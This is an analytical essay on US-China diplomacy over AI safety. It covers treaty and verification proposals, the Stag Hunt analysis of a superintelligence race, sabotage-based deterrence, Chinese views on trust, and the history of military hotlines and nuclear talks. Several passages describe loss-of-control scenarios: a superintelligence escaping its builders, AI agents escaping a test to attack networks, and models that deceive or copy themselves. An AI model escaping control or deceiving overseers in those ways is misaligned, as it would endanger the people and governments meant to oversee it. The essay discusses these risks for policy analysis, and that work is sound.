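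The American government rejected the idea at the same meeting. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls. Amodei supports those controls, so he was asking China to join a safety system while urging Washington to restrict China's supply of chips.

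A slowdown would be harder still. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that leading labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped.

### Why rivals might want a treaty on superintelligence

Governments would accept such terms only if they thought racing was worse. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that governments should think so. They start from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons, and the other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They don't defend either belief, but they give three reasons why anyone who holds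 both should expect a race to end badly.

One danger is war between great powers. Katzke and Futerman, like Bauschard, think Beijing might attack first. Their reason is that superintelligence could disable China's nuclear forces. China might strike American data centres or chip factories, perhaps by cyberattack, and hope to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States might escape this danger, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing. Washington might hide the project, but the data centres are probably too large to conceal. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time to spare for safety. Better protection against spies could stop China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would also give China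 more reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat every army would threaten the country that built it if it escaped, though they do not estimate how likely this is. They add that only very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would have time to match or disrupt slower progress. Fast progress would also leave the least time to work out how to control the system, and competition would tempt both sides to put less effort into doing so.

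If the United States avoids war and keeps control of its AI system, the few people in charge of that system would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup far easier. A race would also push the government to work quickly and in secret, leaving voters and Congress little chance to object. Winning could therefore destroy the American democracy that supporters of the race wanted to protect.

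Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, their table, read in the usual way, gives the racer 0 and the other state 2. Holding back would then be best whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma, so the two numbers are presumably swapped.

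With the numbers switched, a state that believes with probability *p* that its rival will hold back can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, even quite poor verification could be good enough, as Katzke and Futerman claim.

But 0 is a very mild payoff for a state that holds back alone, since by the paper's first assumption that state would be at the mercy of its rival. If the payoff is −100, holding back is better only when *p* is above about 93 per cent. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race would be a disaster too. If a race in which both take part is worth −90, the threshold falls to about 56 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on how much worse it is to lose the race than to run it. People who expect any race to end in extinction see little difference between the two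 and should be willing to sign with only moderate trust, while those who expect the winner to do well need to be almost certain that the other side will comply.

The paper's own numerical example implies a less demanding test. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to below 10 per cent would reverse that decision, so inspectors would not have to catch everything.

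Another part of the argument looks weaker at the end of 2026. Katzke and Futerman expected a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, so that a treaty could stop the project without restricting civilian AI. But in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which MacCarthy and Schonander describe as a version of Mythos with safeguards added, so the commercial product was largely the same system as the model that had alarmed governments.

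The argument also applies only to governments that share its assumptions. A government that expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, has no reason to race to superintelligence and little reason to sign a treaty against it. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to Roytburg, so it is hard to tell whether the president shares those assumptions.

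### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat an attack by a frightened rival as the first danger of a race, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, treats the threat of such an attack as the safeguard. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

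If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Each country would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought this situation already largely existed. They wanted to make it more stable, for example by having governments build data centres far from cities and state clearly how they would escalate.

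Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is attractive because neither government has to believe the other's promises. But each would need excellent information about the other's progress. AI improves in steps, and a software breakthrough inside an existing data centre might be invisible from outside, whereas a nuclear test is easy to detect. The sabotage would also have to cause a long delay, which is difficult if the developer keeps copies of its model in several places. If a government misjudged when to act, it could start the war it was trying to prevent.

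China and the United States would still need to talk if they relied on threats of sabotage to deter each other. A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it, so the two governments would need something like Triolo's red lines. Threats against a rival's data centres also do little to stop terrorists. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to deal with them separately, by keeping advanced chips and the most capable models out of their reach.

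### Do modest talks lead to limits or replace them?

Sheehan describes binding agreements as a bonus and accepts that his approach may not be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander's position is less clear. They say red lines might enter the talks "eventually", after the two sides have rebuilt some trust, but they conclude that the parties should not aim at "a binding treaty, or even shared norms."

Modest talks could help prepare for limits. Two governments cannot cap an ability they measure differently, or report incidents reliably if they disagree about what an incident is. At the Security Council, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Officials who had spent a year comparing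 tests could draft an agreement much faster than strangers. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for the September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research while also exploring a slower pace of development.

A slowdown is a different kind of measure from those Sheehan has in mind. A government has good reason to test whether its own models give users help with pathogens, whatever its rival does, but it would slow down only if its rival did too. To arrange that, the two would have to exchange conditional promises. Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, keeps such bargaining out of the dialogue, so the dialogue could go well for years without bringing a slowdown much closer, unless the governments also bargained elsewhere.

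The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for Amodei's plan to agree on a ban first and verification later. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators spent years on a verification system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the convention still has none.

Modest talks are not necessarily to blame for the lack of limits on AI. In one week of September 2026, the Trump administration proposed an incident channel and rejected global controls, and nothing suggests that it would have accepted the controls if the channel had not been available. Beijing was not pressing for verified limits either. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, it may see such deals as a covert way to contain its rise. On nuclear weapons, it appears to prefer to catch up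 rather than negotiate from a weaker position.

A more serious objection is that negotiations take time. Sheehan writes that if modest talks prove too little, "we will need to adapt quickly". But the two governments needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and the disaster that Amodei fears could come within six to twelve months. If they wait for proof that they need a limit, they may not have time to negotiate one. Scholars and former officials could start drafting the terms in Track 2 talks now, while the official dialogue stays as modest as Sheehan wants.

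## The view that trust and equal treatment must come first

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave American chip controls out of the talks on AI safety. Many Chinese officials and scholars think these controls are the main reason China doubts American intentions, so the talks should address them. They agree that AI could escape human control and that the two governments should discuss this risk. But they reason that if Washington is trying to hold back China's technology industry, an American proposal on AI safety could be part of the same effort. They therefore think serious cooperation on security requires respect and fair access to technology.

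### The official argument

President Xi called for both safety and equal treatment in AI when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the speech, which China Daily published as *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control. He then urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials use the word "overstretching" for American limits on what they regard as ordinary commerce. The foreign ministry used it in November to describe a new American chip rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

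Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun also called talks on AI "integral" to a relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

Building trust first has a practical purpose as well as a diplomatic one. Beijing has more reason to report AI incidents honestly if it does not expect Washington to use the reports against it. If a Chinese company's AI agents escaped from a test and started attacking computers abroad, an immediate report from Beijing could help American engineers protect their networks, but it could also help any American official who wanted to punish the company. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who proposed that the two governments notify each other of such incidents, had also raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies that summer.

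### Xiao Qian's case for cooperating without trust

Xiao Qian, who is second in charge of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, explains the Chinese position and then departs from it. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) wrote in March 2026 that Western governments often expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while in Chinese diplomacy trust is more commonly seen as "a precondition for cooperation rather than its natural byproduct". From that perspective, formal cooperation on a sensitive technology with a deeply distrusted government often looks more dangerous than useful.

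Xiao thinks the distrust is fairly recent. For much of the past decade, Chinese and American researchers discussed safety and ethics at the same conferences. Then Washington began to treat AI as a matter of national security, and many in China came to see American-led rules as an exclusive system meant to contain their country. The technology adds to the distrust because outsiders find it hard to judge an AI system's purpose or risks. Even when both governments fear the same accident, each first asks whether a proposed remedy would help the other side more, which is the relative-gains problem Grieco described.

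But Xiao considers trust unrealistic for now and does not want the two governments to wait for it. She argues that AI changes the usual Chinese reasoning because damage from an out-of-control system could quickly cross borders. She favours exchanging information about AI failures, agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses, discussing misuse at a technical level and setting up crisis channels. The purpose would be "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". Some Americans agree. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who argues that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust or any compromise on national interests.

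Six months later, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao added that progress in official talks probably depends on "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She suggested that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. She also criticised Beijing for asking for technical rather than political discussions without publishing a clear agenda, which left the United States to propose many of the topics.

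The two articles are consistent if governments need more trust for measures that expose them to more harm, as Jervis's hunters do. An emergency contact point, which Xiao suggests as a first step, reveals almost nothing until someone uses it, while inspectors in a laboratory could learn its most valuable secrets.

Xiao's contrast between Chinese and Western habits is probably too simple. China signed confidence-building agreements with India in 1993 and 1996 while the two countries still claimed some of the same territory. The United States also sets preconditions. Since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with China unless Congress authorises the work or NASA certifies that the work meets certain conditions, including one on human rights.

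### The range of Chinese expert opinion

Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at Tsinghua, expects cooperation to produce some of the trust it needs. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun (2026) wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and to begin with less sensitive subjects, such as how to classify AI risks and how automation affects jobs. He thinks talks on ethics and law could help build mutual trust. On military matters, where he sees a persistent lack of trust and no easy way to verify promises, he would build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons rather than rush into anything more ambitious.

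Qi Haotian is more pessimistic. In a Tsinghua collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he argues that military competition in AI is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because China and the United States each hope to use AI to change the balance in their own favour, as well as to protect what they have. If he is right, part of the distrust is well founded, and better communication will not remove it. He still sees a basis for cooperation in managing the risk that AI could make a nuclear war more likely.

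Some Chinese computer scientists have worried for several years about losing control of AI. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, searched Chinese sources for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" and collected what senior scientists and officials had written. Computer scientists at Peking University warned that if AI began to improve itself explosively, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". A national standards committee told companies to be cautious with any model that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection cannot show how common these worries were.

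The same committee's list of security risks included content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system. An agreement to make AI "secure" could therefore mean different things in Beijing and Washington, unless the two sides named the dangers they meant.

Xiao says that Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, have more recently spoken publicly about artificial general intelligence and the need to test it for safety. Rebecca Arcesati, one of the China specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, said that Xi's speech in July contained his first known reference to loss of control in AI specifically, but she was not sure that China's leaders fear what Western safety researchers fear. In an essay published the day before the speech in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, human control had a broader meaning that included preserving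 human judgment.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the same forum that Chinese officials had treated the safety of the most advanced models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but had become more interested as those models approached the frontier. She did not know whether their new statements about safety would lead to action. But if she is right about why their interest grew, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead could reduce it by making the dangers seem distant again.

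### The development claim

China's government says countries should give development and security equal weight. The commerce ministry repeated this principle in October 2026 after Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). For international rules, the principle means that no country should use safety as a reason to deny others AI.

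Supporters of this view worry that a safety rule can favour whoever is ahead when it is written. If governments agreed today that nobody may train a model above a certain size, countries that already had such models could keep using them, while other countries could not train their own. Many developing countries see a precedent in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and required all other members to do without them. In return, the treaty promised those members access to civilian nuclear technology, and some of them have complained ever since that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain.

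AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so a country cut off from it would lose more. Xi warned in Shanghai of a "new historical injustice". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the conference's closing document, called for equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries and for fair competition among companies from every country. It also called on the world's leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and build in safeguards.

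These aims are easy to combine for a weather-warning system, such as the one Xi offered to 30 countries, but much harder to combine for an AI model that can find ways into a power station's computers. Giving the model to every country would treat them equally, but it would also give terrorists more places to steal it from. Keeping it in one country would leave the others exposed to attacks they could not prepare for.

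One way to reduce the problem is to share the protection a model provides without sharing the model. If Claude Mythos found a flaw in a Chinese hospital's software, the hospital could benefit from a description of the flaw without access to the model. This would answer the complaint that safety measures protect only the countries that already lead in AI, though it would not satisfy a government that wants its own companies to build such models.

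### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also created an institution around the development claim. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Besides China, the founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and countries across Africa and Asia (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Neither the United States nor any Western European country was among them.

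Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature ratified it on 6 November. China was the first member to ratify it, and the organisation had 38 founding members by then, according to Cao and Sun's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *More Countries Are Welcome to Join the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

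The organisation is based in Shanghai and is open to all countries. Its main functions are to harmonise technical standards, help different countries' AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). China says it will concentrate on practical help for developing countries. The organisation's published aims include safe AI, but its main functions do not include inspecting laboratories or limiting what members may build.

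Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that the organisation was a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thought Xi was betting that it would attract countries that could not afford the best American models and did not want to follow rules they had no part in writing. She considered the offer better than most of China's earlier ones, but would not believe it was gaining support until a broader range of countries joined. According to Xiao, some people in Washington see the organisation as a reply to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains.

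Both interpretations can be true, since a government can gain influence by offering real help. The main effect on relations with Washington is that China now has a group of partners who can support the development claim at the United Nations, as Pakistan did in September. China also expects the organisation to create trust among its members. An assistant foreign minister described it as a platform for "enhancing mutual trust", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). So Chinese officials accept, at least with friendlier governments, that cooperation can begin before the two sides fully trust each other.

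### Why talking has not produced trust

American and Chinese officials had plenty of contact long before AI became a security issue, but it did not make them trust each other. In *Addressing U.S.-China Strategic Distrust*, Lieberthal and Wang (2012) counted more than sixty regular dialogues between the two governments each year. Kenneth Lieberthal, who had advised President Bill Clinton on Asia, and Wang Jisi, one of China's leading scholars of the United States, each wrote a separate account of why his own country's leaders distrusted the other's. They then wrote their conclusions together.

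Wang and Lieberthal used "strategic distrust" to mean the belief that the other country will pursue its main long-term goals at the expense of one's own. Wang reported that Chinese leaders thought the United States wanted to preserve its dominance by holding China back. Lieberthal reported American fears that China wanted to push the United States out of its leading position in Asia. The two governments understood each other's positions on most current issues fairly well, but they were unsure what the other would do in ten or twenty years, and diplomats' assurances could not remove that uncertainty.

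The sixty dialogues pose a problem for both sides of the argument about whether trust or cooperation comes first. They took place without strategic trust, so trust cannot be necessary for every kind of cooperation, but years of dialogue did not create trust either.

*Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (Kydd 2005) models a state that does not know whether its rival would honour an agreement or exploit it. Friendly speeches reveal little, because both types of rival would make them. A rival can show that it is trustworthy only by taking a step that an exploiter would find too damaging. The step must be large enough that an exploiter would not take it just to cheat later, when more is at stake, but small enough that an honest government would dare to take it.

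Kydd's main example is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union could stay safe without those tanks but would have needed them to attack Western Europe, so the announcement gave Western leaders evidence of peaceful intentions that decades of Soviet speeches about peace had not.

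### A convincing step for each country

The United States could tell China about flaws that American AI models had found in software used by Chinese hospitals and power companies. Once Chinese engineers fixed the flaws, American spies could no longer use them. That loss would be serious if the American government wanted to be able to shut down Chinese power stations, but small if it mainly wanted to prevent accidents and terrorism.

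Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington wants cooperation rather than a weaker China. It believes there is a 90 per cent chance that a cooperative Washington would hand over the flaws, and a 20 per cent chance that an exploitative one would. If Washington hands them over, Beijing's trust should rise to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 75 per cent. A second, equally informative step would raise it to about 93 per cent, just above the 91 per cent needed by the hunter in the Stag Hunt who would starve if the other left. If both kinds of American government were equally likely to take a step, Beijing's trust would stay at 40 per cent.

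But Beijing could not see which flaws Washington had kept for itself, so disclosing a few trivial ones would prove nothing. American companies would also need to fix their own copies of the software first, in case Chinese hackers used the same information against them.

China could delay the release of a leading open-weight model if tests showed that it could help someone make a pathogen. To convince Washington that this was the reason, China would have to publish enough of the results to support it, leaving out the dangerous details, and let scientists from a third country, perhaps Singapore, repeat the tests. Closing the model would not be enough on its own. Arcesati notes media reports that China may restrict access to some of its open models, but it is unclear whether the reason is safety or a wish to stop know-how from leaking abroad.

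Suppose China would lose users and influence worth 4 points if it delayed the release of a dangerous AI model. A government that fears terrorists values the added safety at 3 and the improved chance of American cooperation at 3, so it delays the release. A government that only wants to catch up values them at 1 and 2, so it releases the model. Washington can then infer from a delay which kind of government it is dealing with. But if Washington offers chips worth another 2 points in exchange for a delay, the second government delays as well, because its total gain of 5 now exceeds its loss of 4. The bargain might still be worthwhile, since the dangerous model would stay unpublished, but Washington could no longer use the delay to tell the two kinds of government apart.

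This is a problem for anyone who wants to use trade to build trust. Chinese restraint in return for fair access to chips, or under the "maximum pressure" McGuire recommends, would be weaker evidence of Beijing's intentions than restraint it chose for itself. Likewise, American concessions that Beijing obtains by threatening to leave the talks would be weaker evidence of Washington's intentions than voluntary ones.

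### Are the conditions a form of leverage?

American sceptics can object that China's conditions are a way to get something for nothing. They can argue that if talks on AI safety protect both countries, Washington should not have to make concessions to get China to attend. "Respect" also has no agreed test, so Beijing can say it is missing whenever it wants a concession. McGuire's account of the 2024 Geneva meeting, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls, is an early version of this objection. Sceptics gained another example two months later, when China suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

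The Chinese side replies that Washington links issues too. China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue of 2026 as part of the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent has spoken for the United States on AI incidents while threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions. Even McGuire, who would keep chip controls off the agenda, wants to tighten them so that China will accept limits on AI.

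The reply is fair, but it does not show that linking these issues is wise. A government that makes an emergency hotline depend on a dispute over chips risks losing the hotline when the dispute gets worse, which may be when it needs one most.

Beijing's behaviour in November 2026 suggests that its conditions are flexible. On 16 November, the foreign ministry was asked whether an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries would affect the coming summit. It criticised "exclusive circles" but said the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (Zeng, *The Two Sides Remain in Communication on the China-US Leaders' Meeting*, 2026, in Chinese). The next day, the commerce ministry said the new US chip rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced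 semiconductors*, 2026). Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen two days later.

A summit lets foreigners see little of China's AI industry, and Xi had other reasons to hold one, including the trade truce. His government would probably insist on its conditions much more firmly if the United States asked to send inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

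## Whether distrust stops military and nuclear cooperation

China and the United States have made military agreements despite distrusting each other. They have had an agreement on safety at sea since 1998 and rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft since 2014, as well as telephone lines between their presidents and between their defence ministries. But one government or the other has broken off contact at least eight times since 1999, often when contact would have been most useful.

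### Agreements at sea and in the air

In October 1994 the American aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk and its planes tracked a Chinese submarine in the Yellow Sea, and China sent fighters towards them. Nobody fired, but the two militaries had no agreed way to discuss such encounters. In January 1998 their defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers meet every year to talk about safety. It contained no rules of conduct, unlike the 1972 agreement that barred the American and Soviet navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships.

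The agreement did little good when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided on 1 April 2001, about 110 kilometres off the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed without permission at a Chinese base. China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew China's commanders, but for hours he could not get anyone in authority to take his calls. Diplomats ended the crisis with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and the unauthorised landing.

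The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, then stopped most military exchanges with China and had his staff review the rest case by case. Officers held a special meeting under the maritime agreement that September, but senior defence talks did not resume until December 2002.

The two memoranda of 2014 filled some of the gaps. Under the memorandum on notification, each side decides which activities to report. Under the one on encounters, captains and pilots should keep a safe distance and say by radio who they are and what they are doing. Annexes added in 2015 cover encounters between aircraft and the use of the defence telephone line in a crisis.

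Neither memorandum covers the two governments' actual disagreement, which is over where ships and aircraft may go. The United States claims the right to gather intelligence anywhere beyond 12 nautical miles from China's coast, but China objects to American surveillance within 200 nautical miles. Rules of conduct can prevent a pilot's mistake, but they help much less when a government wants its pilots to frighten the other side away. Although the rules were in force, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. The Pentagon later reported that such interceptions fell after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, so Beijing could probably reduce them when it wanted to.

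### The break of August 2022

On 2 August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, landed in Taiwan. China responded with missile launches and large exercises around the island, and on 5 August its foreign ministry announced it was breaking off eight kinds of contact. It cancelled a planned call between regional military commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change.

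Biden and Xi still met in November 2022, as did their defence ministers. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The next Chinese minister, Li Shangfu, refused to hold talks with Austin in Singapore that June because of American sanctions imposed on Li in 2018. The Pentagon said China had turned down or ignored more than a dozen requests for senior meetings since 2021, so China's reluctance began before Pelosi's trip.

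On 15 November 2023, fifteen months after the break, Biden and Xi agreed in California to restore the three military channels. The defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and the maritime meetings in April, but the regional commanders did not speak until September. All three channels resumed without either government changing its position on Taiwan.

The channels were still fragile. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos, a month after a new American arms sale to Taiwan. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that this was the first time the talks had broken down in a year. The channels had also been fragile before the Pelosi visit. ChinaFile's *The Future of China-U.S. Military Relations* (2019) described several fairly stable years before events in late 2018 showed how easily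 the relationship could deteriorate.

### What each government thinks a hotline is for

American officials see a hotline as a safety device. If American and Chinese warships collide, each government can use it to tell the other that the collision was an accident before anyone orders a response. These officials therefore consider it reckless to close the line in protest.

Many Chinese officials and strategists think a hotline could encourage risky behaviour. They think American forces will patrol closer to China if they expect a telephone call to resolve any accident, and they compare a hotline to giving a seat belt to a driver who speeds. When Li Shangfu was asked in Singapore how to avoid collisions, he answered that foreign warships and aircraft should stay away from waters near China.

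The Chinese argument is logically sound, but there is little sign that American forces behave as it assumes. If a hotline halved the chance that a collision leads to fighting, the total danger would rise only if American forces responded by running more than twice as many risky patrols. American patrols continued through 2022 and 2023, when most of the channels were closed. China also objects to the surveillance itself, since even a perfectly safe flight collects intelligence on Chinese submarines, and a government that wants such flights to stop may prefer them to remain a little dangerous.

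This would help explain the unanswered calls. The two governments set up a phone line between their presidents in 1998. When American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the US government said was a mistake, President Bill Clinton waited a week before President Jiang Zemin would speak to him. Prueher also had trouble getting through in 2001, as did Austin in 2023. Kurt Campbell, Biden's senior adviser on Asia, said that when Americans tried a hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room.

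This silence is only partly tactical. Chinese officers have little authority to speak for their government, and the Communist Party's leaders may take many hours to settle on a position. A duty officer who answers the phone before then risks saying something the leaders will later contradict. The United States also usually has more to gain from a quick call, because most of the incidents happen near China.

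General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, had more success reaching the Chinese military when China was the side that was afraid. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack. Milley called his Chinese counterpart to say that none was coming, and called again after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. He got through both times. Two calls prove little, but they suggest that Chinese leaders use these channels when they want the information.

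### The memorandum on crisis communications

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The Chinese statement gave few details. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, nonetheless saw an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship.

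The memorandum appears to have still been unsigned after the Shenzhen summit in November. On 2 and 3 November, a working group on preventing crises held its fourth meeting in Washington. Officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). On 13 November, a spokesman for China's defence ministry described the meeting without mentioning a signature. Two days later, the Russian magazine *Profile*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, wrote that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the negotiations, which the two sides were trying to conclude before the summit. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention the memorandum.

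If the report about the American disagreements is right, this delay would reverse the usual pattern, in which Washington asks for channels and Beijing hesitates. The delay would also show that a government can hold up a safety measure for internal reasons that have little to do with its rival.

Signing the memorandum would not add much by itself, because the 2015 annex already provides for crisis calls. The memorandum would be more useful if it specified who must answer, how soon, and whether the line stays open during a dispute over Taiwan. Neither government has published a text.

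Meanwhile, the older arrangements are working. From 18 to 20 November, officers from both countries met in Shanghai under the 1998 agreement and reviewed how the 2014 rules of conduct had worked over the year, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). They met in the same week that Beijing threatened countermeasures over American chip rules. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said that emergency mechanisms could stop an unexpected incident from escalating, which is close to the American view of hotlines.

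### Nuclear talks and the arithmetic of a smaller arsenal

The two countries have had much less contact on nuclear weapons. On 6 November 2023 officials met in Washington for the first formal arms-control talks in almost five years. The Americans suggested modest steps to reduce risk, such as advance notice of missile launches. The following May, a senior State Department official told Congress that China had declined a second meeting and given no substantive reply to the proposals. In July 2024, when the talks had already been stalled for some months, China's foreign ministry suspended them and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

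Some cooperation on nuclear risks continued even then. In September 2024 China told Washington in advance that it would fire a long-range missile into the Pacific, which it had not done in over forty years. In November, Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The U.S. and Russian totals include retired warheads waiting for dismantlement; the United States keeps about 3,700 for use. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. No treaty now limits any of these arsenals. New START, the last nuclear pact between Washington and Moscow, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads until it expired in February 2026.

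Beijing says it refuses three-way reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. A cut of 10 per cent all round would leave the United States with about 4,500 warheads and China with about 540, still a ratio of more than eight to one. A common ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal, and Washington would probably not regard that as arms control. China says the two largest nuclear powers should make deep cuts first. It has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and has proposed a treaty in which the nuclear powers promise each other the same. The United States will not make that promise, partly because its allies rely on its nuclear protection.

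China also has reason to fear inspections. Suppose an American first strike could destroy 90 per cent of 600 warheads. The surviving 60 would still outnumber the 44 interceptors that protect the American mainland from long-range missiles. If inspections helped American planners find more of the missiles, and the strike could then destroy 95 per cent, only 30 would survive. The interceptors are unreliable, and commanders would fire several at each warhead, but a Chinese planner cannot assume they will miss. The same loss of secrecy would do much less damage to a country with thousands of warheads. Inspecting nuclear weapons is still simpler than inspecting AI, because warheads and missiles are objects that inspectors can count.

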